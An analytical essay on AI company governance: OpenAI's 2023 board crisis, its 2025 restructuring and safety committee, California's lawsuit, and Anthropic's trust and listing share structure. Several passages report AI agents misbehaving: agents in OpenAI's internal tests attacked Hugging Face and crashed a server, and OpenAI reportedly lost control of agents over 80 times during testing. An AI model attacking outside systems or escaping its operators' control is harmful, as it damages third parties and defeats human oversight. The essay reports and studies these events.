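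Few of these witnesses were neutral. Musk, Murati and Sutskever each run a competitor of OpenAI. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* quotes the judge as saying that the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". The jury's verdict against Musk in May 2026 concerned his own claims, so it didn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman. The most reliable testimony is probably what embarrassed the witness. Murati and Sutskever, for example, gain nothing by admitting that they built the case against Altman and then signed the letter supporting him.

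### Did legal control count for nothing?

The most cynical interpretation is that governance structure is worthless, since the nonprofit's board had full legal control on Friday and had lost it by the following Wednesday. The directors' authority was very clear, and even WilmerHale accepted that they were entitled to dismiss Altman. Microsoft had no formal say, but it was discussing who should govern OpenAI. Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

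The way the crisis ended doesn't fit this well, however. Neither Altman, Microsoft nor the staff had the power to reinstate him. After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still three of the four remaining directors, and the bylaws gave nobody else the right to remove them. The employees had to ask them to resign, and Altman had to bargain. He gave up his board seat, accepted a review of his conduct and agreed that D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, would stay on the board. He wrote to the Microsoft executives that the arrangement was "bullshit" but that he wanted to save the company. According to remarks by Taylor reported by California Insider, the outgoing directors "technically" appointed their own successors.

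These concessions were real but didn't last long, and Altman was back on the board in under four months. Legal control seems to have given the directors a place in the negotiation and some influence over the terms, but no way to run the company once the staff had turned against them. An ordinary start-up's board would probably never have got that far, because investors who wanted to keep the chief executive would have had seats on it.

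Knowing what the directors expected on 20 and 21 November would help show how much their legal power mattered in practice. Murati's text suggests that on Sunday night they were prepared to lose everyone, but two days later they gave in. If they concluded that OpenAI could not pay its bills or keep its computers running, their power had reached a practical limit that no bylaw could change. If they could have carried on with a few remaining staff, the structure gave them enough power and they chose not to use it. The testimony made public so far does not cover those two days from the directors' side in enough detail to tell which was the case.

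### Would a better explanation have saved the decision?

A more forgiving account is that the structure worked as designed but the directors wasted it by explaining too little. They acted suddenly, published a vague accusation, and then said almost nothing while Altman's supporters told their side. Nadella testified that nobody ever gave him a specific incident and that "it was sort of amateur city," according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever said the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The staff saw none of the 52 pages of allegations that the directors had.

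This account doesn't explain why the two people who knew the allegations best also signed the letter. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati had supplied most of its evidence. She also texted Altman that the directors had walked her through all the reasons why he couldn't be chief executive. Both testified that they were moved by the prospect of the company's collapse, which a clearer press release would have done little to prevent.

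Publishing the memo could also have backfired. Much of it was second-hand, and Altman could easily have found errors in it. The evidence would have carried more weight coming from Murati, who was the interim chief executive and had first-hand complaints. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Toner also said Murati had told the directors that she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position could determine the outcome.

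The directors' mistake was probably more in their preparation than in their wording. They dismissed Altman before they knew whether Murati, his interim replacement, would defend the dismissal. Interviews with a good sample of the signatories could test this by asking whether they would have signed if Murati had described what she had seen on 17 November. Later events are weaker evidence. Altman has kept his job since Toner's allegations became public in May 2024, but by then the signatories were no longer deciding whether to sign.

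### Whom were the staff loyal to?

The letter appears to be strong evidence that culture decided the matter. In it, 97% of the workforce threatened to resign over Altman's removal, which most obviously suggests that they were loyal to him. Employees also posted hearts for Altman and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media. The directors held the legal power, but the company's shared loyalties overrode it.

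The same number makes the inference unreliable. In a company of 770 people, 97% rarely agree on anything, and OpenAI's staff certainly didn't agree about Altman, because his two best-informed critics also signed. Sutskever told the court that he "simply cared for" the company and didn't want it destroyed. Murati, who had called Altman deceptive, was texting Nadella about the danger of losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and Musk. Others may have signed because their colleagues had, or because they feared the retaliation that Toner described. Refusing also took some courage and achieved very little once most of the staff had signed.

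Safety culture is different from affection for a leader. The signatories accused the board of damaging the mission rather than rejecting it themselves. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was worried by the new directors' lack of "the same kind of safety experience", so concern about safety didn't disappear when Altman returned. But nobody had built a habit of bringing such concerns to the board, or of seeing the board as the body meant to act on them. McCauley and Toner had visited the office mainly for board meetings, as far as Sutskever could recall, and he hadn't dealt with either of them often.

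An anonymous survey at the time could have shown whether employees signed the letter because they supported Altman or because they feared the company would collapse. Without one, time stamps on the signatures would help. If hundreds signed in the first hour, before the letter's success looked certain, loyalty or conviction is the more likely explanation. A slow start followed by a rush would suggest that people were joining the winning side. Either way, staff decided the outcome only in the sense that the directors could not withstand their threat to quit, and their reasons for signing are much less clear.

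### How much did money explain?

The employees also had a financial interest in ending the crisis. The sale to Thrive would have let them cash out shares at a very high price, but it was at risk while Altman was out. It went ahead after he returned. Microsoft's offer then made their threat to leave credible, because researchers who resigned in protest could now do similar work for the same boss at Microsoft instead of giving up a salary.

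Microsoft's motives were commercial, and Nadella was fairly open about this. He testified that his priority was continuity for Microsoft's customers and that he was "very worried" about a mass departure. He denied ever demanding Altman's reinstatement, but McCauley, another witness, remembered him wanting to "restore things to as they had been".

But none of the 13 or 14 candidates Microsoft suggested for the new board got a seat at first, The American Bazaar reported. One of Nadella's suggestions, the former Gates Foundation chief executive Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined in March 2024. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his advice and that Altman had started the discussions. Nadella's influence looks more like that of an important customer and supplier than that of an owner.

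It is hard to tell how far money motivated the staff. An employee who cared only about selling shares had reason to want the crisis over, but any chief executive whom Thrive and Microsoft trusted would have served that purpose as well as Altman. Carrying out their threat to leave would also have been expensive, because the shares of a company with no staff are worth very little. Sutskever, who had more at stake than almost anyone, testified that losing his equity didn't concern him that weekend. His lawyer wouldn't let him say what it was worth then, which makes the claim difficult to weigh.

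Two documents could settle much of the question of whether employees would really have left: the sale agreement, which would show whether Thrive could withdraw if Altman left, and whatever Microsoft put in writing about compensating employees for lost OpenAI shares. If Microsoft promised to match the shares' value, employees would have lost little money by leaving, and the threat was real. If it promised nothing, many of the signatories were probably bluffing, and the board might have found that out by waiting another week. Comparing signatories with non-signatories won't help much, because only about 25 people didn't sign, too few to learn much from.

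### Was a safety promise at stake?

Some of the people who know the events best would say the crisis had little to do with safety commitments. The directors weren't trying to stop a model or enforce a threshold. WilmerHale ruled out concerns about product safety as the cause of the firing, and Murati testified that her complaints were "completely management related". On this view, the crisis was an ordinary boardroom fight about a chief executive's honesty and doesn't prove that safety promises fail.

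Three pieces of testimony complicate this. Toner charged that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes, among other things. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviews models before release. *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked if Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no. McCauley spoke of doubts about whether the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

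The evidence for the incident with the safety board is weaker than it sounds. The incident seems to be the one in Sutskever's memo about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had believed what Murati told him. Her testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman said to her, but not of what the company then did.

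WilmerHale's finding and the directors' accounts can both be accurate, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive over a general lack of candour that extends to safety. The directors' statement on 19 November said that Altman's lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". This suggests that the crisis tested OpenAI's public promise that a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity would govern its work. The directors believed that Altman was making this impossible, but firing him caused enormous upheaval and the promise didn't hold.

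The crisis is therefore good evidence about whether companies keep commitments to be governed by someone else, but poor evidence about whether they keep commitments to delay or withhold a model. If the board had blocked a specific release and had test results to show the staff, the reaction might or might not have been different. The full findings of the WilmerHale review and the safety board's records on GPT-4 Turbo would show how large a part safety played. Without them, the crisis is most fairly described as a dispute about honesty in which safety was one of the subjects.

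### The opposite of what the directors wanted

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who with Idan Reiter compared AI companies' guardians to those at Ben & Jerry's, argues that the directors put investors at risk and "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". They thought Altman could not lead a safe OpenAI, but he still leads it. The directors who cared about safety have left, as have leading researchers who shared their concerns. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors' attempt to increase safety therefore seems to have reduced it.

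Some of Campbell's testimony supports him. She said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, and would also dissolve its Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. She didn't think OpenAI could achieve its mission without that kind of work.

One objection is that Fried treats everything after November 2023 as a result of the firing. Campbell described a company that was moving from research towards products during her years there, and Murati was complaining about the pursuit of revenue in 2022. Altman and Sutskever were discussing Toner's departure before the board dismissed Altman. Sutskever said he left in 2024 because he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better. OpenAI might well have lost its most safety-minded directors and researchers anyway, only more slowly. Fried's claim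 is also a little too sweeping, because D'Angelo, who voted for the dismissal, still sits on the nonprofit's board.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit board's most important task includes choosing and evaluating the chief executive, and that dismissal is appropriate if the board finds that he isn't advancing the mission. If Altman had released a model without a safety review and misled colleagues about it, Schizer said, the board could not have accepted that even if the model had turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming facts that Musk's side still had to prove. But his general point doesn't depend on those facts. A board that is too afraid of the consequences to ever dismiss a chief executive effectively has no power to do so.

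That defends the directors' right to act, and perhaps their decision, but not how they carried it out. According to WilmerHale, they did not foresee that the dismissal would destabilise the company. Fried's objection applies most strongly here, because a guardian who tries to remove a chief executive and fails may be worse off than one who waits. The directors lost their seats, and their successors know what happened to them. Altman learned that he could survive a dismissal. If the directors had spent another month checking Sutskever's memo and securing Murati's public support, they might still have lost, but they would have risked less on a guess about how the staff would react.

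## Did nonprofit control survive OpenAI's restructuring?

Nonprofit control of OpenAI survived in law. Less than a year after the board crisis, OpenAI was planning to end it, but the company dropped the plan in May 2025. The restructuring it completed that October left the OpenAI Foundation with the power to choose the company's directors and to stop the release of a model. However, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control.

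### The plan that OpenAI withdrew

Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit public benefit corporation. The first proposal would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law interviewed in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), says earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out charitable grants.

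The nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to the mission, and this plan would have taken away their main means of carrying it out. If any of them resisted, they didn't stop OpenAI from proposing it to the regulators. Most discussions of mission guardians are about whether outsiders will strip them of their powers, but here the organisation that the guardian governed offered to give those powers up.

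Several groups opposed OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control. On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charitable nature of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus, but OpenAI had already abandoned the plan. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company was also pending.

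Jennings attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) likewise describes a year and a half of investigation, covering both the first plan and the revised one, and concessions won through long negotiation. Officials tend to credit themselves in press releases, but this account is plausible because, before closing the deal, OpenAI wanted both offices to agree not to object, and the petitioners had no comparable leverage.

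### What the Foundation kept and what it lost

The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The memorandum with the California Attorney General describes only the appointment power as "sole", so others, perhaps the other stockholders, may also be able to remove a director. This probably matters less than it seems, since the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

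The Foundation also kept its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee's legal power to halt a release comes from a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024 and from a contract between the nonprofit and the company. The contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security, and OpenAI has to send the contract and any material amendment to the California Attorney General. As of September 2026, OpenAI had published neither the consent nor the contract, so outsiders knew the committee's powers only from summaries.

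Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. If so, the attorneys general made an existing veto harder to take away rather than winning a new one. A board that creates a committee by written consent can presumably dissolve it the same way, but OpenAI has now represented to a state that the committee will keep its authority, and must give advance notice of any material change.

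The Foundation did lose something large. The old structure capped investors' returns, and *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a freelance journalist's account written on the day of the approval, reports that regulators agreed to let OpenAI abolish the caps. In exchange, the Foundation received a shareholding that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

That shareholding could conflict with the Foundation's role as a guardian. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, ten times what it has pledged to give away over a year. Its directors wouldn't lose their own money, so they have less temptation than an investor to protect the share price. But a director who cares about curing diseases could still want the price to rise, and the temptation may be harder to notice because the money would go to good causes.

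Aprill reasonably considers the final settlement better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, because the nonprofit kept meaningful control over the business. Not For Private Gain compares the settlement with OpenAI's previous structure and calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", although it accepts that the nonprofit kept its most important safety responsibility. The two assessments are compatible, since they differ mainly in what they compare the settlement with.

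### What the attorneys general can do now

An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf over OpenAI's nonprofit, but nobody can do so over Anthropic's trust. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Both offices had staff to use these powers, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal.

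Delaware also obtained a slightly firmer promise about the OpenAI Charter. California's memorandum only requires the company to publish the Charter, but according to Delaware's summary of its own conditions, the company must use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. If that summary is accurate, Not For Private Gain's view that the agreements require the company to adopt the Charter has more support than it would from California's text alone.

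The memorandum gives California continuing access to OpenAI:

- Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in its special stock's rights, or a headquarters outside California.
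- The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change and send the Foundation the bill.
- The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

If the Foundation's board decided to give up its special stock, California would get three weeks' notice but no veto, and an attorney general who objected would probably have to persuade a court. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) immediately reported that critics thought the deal had many gaps.

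A share listing could expose one of them. OpenAI was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner. Selling shares that carry no vote on directors does not, on a plain reading, trigger the 21-day notice or require the Foundation's approval. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing. As of September 2026, the group knew of no amendment to the company's charter since the restructuring.

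The attorneys general had the most influence while OpenAI still needed their agreement, and they used that influence to extract about 20 concessions. After the deal closed, they had to rely on meetings, notices and lawsuits.

Outside enforcement therefore explains the survival of nonprofit control better than the Charter or the directors' sense of duty does. But the enforcers got their authority from the nonprofit structure, which worked in 2025 mostly because it allowed them to intervene. If OpenAI had begun as an ordinary company, Jennings would have had no charitable beneficiaries to represent, and Bonta would have had no charitable assets to protect.

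### Nearly the same people on both boards

At the end of the first year, critics published *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades OpenAI's compliance with the agreements. The same critics had complained to Bonta in May 2026 that the board structure did not protect independent oversight. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes, mainly from the membership of the two boards, that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent.

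Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano are the only members of the Foundation's eleven-person board who are not also directors of the company. If a simple majority still decides, as it did in 2023, removing a company director takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano would have to win over four of the other nine members, who include Altman and would be judging colleagues or themselves.

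The critics also object to the directors' business interests. Not For Private Gain notes that the two directors appointed in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Drawing on documents from the Musk trial, *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. The memorandum requires a majority of independent directors, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

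None of this proves that a director has put profit ahead of safety. D'Angelo, for one, voted to fire Altman in 2023. Aprill's more modest concern is harder to dismiss. She told Stokel-Walker that for directors with a seat on the commercial board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Critics tend to overlook a benefit of overlap between the nonprofit and company boards. Directors who sit on the company's board receive its papers and know its managers, whereas the independent directors of 2023 had plenty of distance from the company but were poorly informed about it. Overlapping directors are also supposed to apply the same test in both roles on safety questions, because company directors may consider only the mission on those questions. The rule on nonprofit-only directors is meant to combine some independence with some access to information. Kolter has the right to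 observe every company board and committee meeting and to receive all the safety information that the company's directors get. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano is a non-voting observer on the same board.

Two people may be too few for this to work. *OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 a last-minute move, made during an uproar about OpenAI's safety. "Last-minute" is a little harsh, since the deadline was still about seven weeks away, but the Foundation had waited more than ten months.

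Delaware asked for at least two nonprofit directors with no seat on the company's board, while California asked that "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, serve only the nonprofit. Read strictly, California's wording could mean that an existing director should have left the company's board, cutting the overlap from nine to eight. But "current" may just mean serving at the deadline, and even the critics accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

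The Foundation did at least choose someone who would be hard to use as a figurehead. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these figures were subjective. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

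### The missing word

OpenAI's 2024 tax filing left "safely" out of the mission statement, which *OpenAI Report Card* treats as part of a wider retreat from safety. The omission has less legal effect than headlines suggest, because the memorandum defines the mission as the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form doesn't amend. In the announcement that set out her conditions, Jennings described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology".

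The wording of the mission could still matter, because the company's directors must judge safety questions by the mission alone. If the mission is simply that AGI should benefit everyone, a director can argue that releasing a powerful model widely and early serves it, even if the model has known weaknesses. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have made a related argument, writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

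They may be right. But a rule that excludes shareholders' interests doesn't make directors cautious, and a decision can suit both the shareholders and the mission as directors see it. An explicit duty of safe development makes the argument for release somewhat harder to win, which is a good reason for any court interpreting the rule to have the full text of the certificate.

OpenAI also has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If OpenAI classifies a decision as commercial, it can consider stockholders' interests and may not need the committee's approval.

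### The committee's record

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman or a designee first decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The committee then acts as a check on that decision. The framework predates the restructuring, and when Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September 2026, it still did not reflect the committee's power to stop a release.

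The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony of 12 May 2026. He said that, besides making the two formal requests for a delay, the committee had often asked for more information or data before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. These informal delays may be the stronger evidence, because managers who expect hard questions have a reason to prepare better answers, and nobody outside the company would hear about it.

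Kolter did not name the models or give dates. His committee has existed since 2024, so the delays could have come before the restructuring, after it, or both, and it is impossible to tell whether the agreements changed how the committee behaves. The length of the delays also matters, because a three-month delay while competing with Anthropic would be a real test of the veto, whereas a three-day wait for a missing test result would do the company little harm.

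There is no public evidence that the committee caused any of the well-known pauses of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the development and release of its most capable model while it strengthened safeguards, but does not mention the committee. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained why OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have pressed for these decisions privately, or management may have acted alone.

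The Hugging Face incident shows a limit of any power over releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in OpenAI's internal tests, before there was a release to veto. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to an evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, three days after agents had crashed an internal server. The committee's mandate covers development as well as release, so it could have demanded changes if it had known. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

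Part-time directors can hardly follow events like these day by day. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to helping it oversee the company, though it had hired people for its grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. That accurately describes who does the daily work, but it also suggests that oversight isn't the first thing he associates with the nonprofit.

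| What OpenAI agreed to | What outsiders could confirm by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The committee can halt a release | Two formal requests for delay, with no models or dates |
| A contract gives the committee a right of approval | OpenAI had not published the contract |
| The company supplies the Foundation with staff and resources | No sign of dedicated oversight staff as of September |
| At least two directors serve only the nonprofit | Kolter from the start, Christiano from September 2026 |
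| The company reports publicly every year on its mission | No report as of September; the first was due around the end of October |
| OpenAI's leaders meet California officials regularly | Nothing about the meetings was public |

Aprill's comment that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" applies to most of the table. The promises about who sits on which board are easy to check, and OpenAI kept the important one. But the committee's effectiveness depends on promises about information and resources, which are hard to check.

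Some employees seem to regard the committee as a place to take complaints, though the evidence is slight. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other advisory bodies because these held "oversight responsibility for safety". Few people at OpenAI seem to have thought of the nonprofit's directors that way in 2023.

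### What the Musk verdict left undecided

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, asked a court to decide the question that the attorneys general had settled by negotiation. He brought two civil claims against Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, including one for breach of charitable trust. His lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had wanted to profit personally from OpenAI despite its founding mission. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk also argued that the nonprofit still existed but the company had sidelined it.

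Musk's claims failed in May 2026 because he had filed them too late. A late claim fails even if the accusation is true, so the court didn't decide whether OpenAI's founders had made a binding charitable promise, or whether anyone had broken it. If Musk won an appeal on the timing, a court would presumably still have to try those questions.

The lawsuit's most lasting contribution may be the evidence it produced, including Kolter's account of the delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit, which the public would not otherwise have. Musk's lawyers had every reason to present the record in the worst light, so the trial does not prove that OpenAI betrayed its mission, but the verdict does not amount to approval of the restructuring either.

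The attorneys general remain the natural parties to bring such a claim. California agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the information OpenAI provided was accurate and complete, and it reserved its other rights.

### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, about a year after the memorandum, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, one under California's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance, both of which can be brought against almost any business. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, that it broke its own internal policies, and that the attack resulted from a culture that prioritises growth over safety.

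These allegations are unproven. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The dispute over whether OpenAI shared enough information with the state bears most directly on nonprofit control. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. He also says it answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. The memorandum had promised regular meetings and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. If Bonta is right, a state with subpoena powers and a signed agreement struggled to find out what was happening inside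 the company, and a committee of part-time directors may have struggled too. If OpenAI is right, the channels for sharing information were working and Bonta sued anyway.

Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he describes. The Foundation, whose role is to guard OpenAI's mission, already has the authority to require many of the same changes. By naming it as a defendant, Bonta is treating it as responsible for conduct it was supposed to prevent. Its best defence would be a record of what its committee knew about the tests, when it knew, and what it told the company to do.

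## Can Anthropic's trust hold the company to its mission?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can change who sits on the company's board, but while the founders remain, it can probably hold the company to its mission only if they accept its actions. Under the share structure Anthropic set up for its listing in November 2026, the founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trust. The trust protects the mission fairly well from outside investors but much less from the founders.

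Anthropic's trustees are not employees or investors and, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they don't sit on the board of the company they oversee. But they have no committee that can halt a release.

### How the trust gets its power

In 2023 Anthropic created a new kind of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the trust. Class T carries no right to profits, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow as time passed and as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, by September 2027. The gradual schedule let the company and its investors watch the trustees at work before handing them control. That was sensible for an untested institution, but it gave the trust the least power while Anthropic was choosing its early products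 and backers.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees now choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Management can therefore influence their choice.

Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and get no shares. They therefore lose no money when a product is delayed. The salary could still make some trustees reluctant to lose the post, but to keep it they mainly have to satisfy their fellow trustees, not the managers.

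The trustees also need to know what is going on inside the company. Not knowing this was the main weakness of OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. Weinberg and Pau's source says the trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. Anthropic's written safety policy also came to require that the trustees be consulted before the board changed it, and that they receive reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its release. This is more than McCauley and Toner had. But the trustees rely on what management sends them, and they can respond to a report only by giving advice or changing the directors.

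### The rules for overruling the trust

Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to come by agreement between the trustees and the board or the stockholders. The override clause was for cases where the trustees refused. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was, because Anthropic had published neither its terms nor the size of the majority that could change them. It also pointed out that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders disliked.

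Besides the override clause, the post raised the concern that the company and long-standing stockholders might also be able to push the trustees aside by suing them. This concern now looks weaker, because the right to sue seems to be an ordinary feature of Delaware law that matters only if the trustees break their own rules.

Critics obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the document a company files with the state to set out its share classes and their rights, and found the voting thresholds for changing the trust. This answered part of the first worry, but they still didn't know who owned how much of the voting stock. If a change needs 85% of the votes, any group holding more than 15% can block it. At 75%, the group needs more than 25%. The risk of a change therefore depended on whether Google, Amazon or the founders held that much. The certificate listed shares by funding round,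 so readers could roughly estimate each investor's stake by combining it with press reports of who had invested in each round.

Delaware law ordinarily lets stockholders vote on a change to the certificate of incorporation only after the board has proposed it. If the trust elects most of the board, the directors it elected could refuse to propose the change, which would make the clause much harder to use than its critics feared. In 2023, Anthropic described a way to make changes without the trustees' consent but did not mention the directors' consent. However, lawyers can keep directors from blocking the change by writing the override into the certificate in advance, so that the trust's powers end automatically once enough stockholders vote for it.

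### The share structure at the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares. The public version was published on 26 October and described five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
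| F | Founder LLC, an entity made up of seven founders | A single share with 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with almost no other votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a limited set of special matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

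The founders' power doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they own. New share sales can't dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. They needed something like this to keep control, because they own unusually little of the company. Weinberg and Pau put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of the seven founders, including certain options, or about 1.7 billion in total. At the opening price of $111.50, a company worth $2 trillion has about 18 billion shares, so the founders have just over half of the general votes with about a tenth of the stock.

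Anthropic's arrangement spreads this power more widely than most technology companies with special founder shares do. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone controls more than half the votes. At Anthropic, each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Amodei needs three of the others to agree with him. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't one of the seven, and raises the concern that as few as four people can control the company's general votes. However, none of those four could control the votes alone.

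The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that Anthropic also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even long-term ones. Such warnings help protect the company legally, because investors who buy shares after reading that it may put safety ahead of profit will find it harder to claim later that it misled them. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the document as a whole plays down both the danger of the technology and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

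### Three seats or four?

Press accounts differ on how many directors the trust controls. The Tech Portal counted four of the seven at the listing. In another account, the trust has three, plus a seventh director who needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

These accounts most likely describe the same arrangement. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, writes that the trust's directors make up a majority of the board, except that one seat is "trickier". If that seat is the one that needs the committee's consent, the trust formally has four seats but can fill only three without the founders' agreement. Statements that the trust controls a majority correctly describe who casts the vote, but they overstate what the trustees can do against the founders' wishes.

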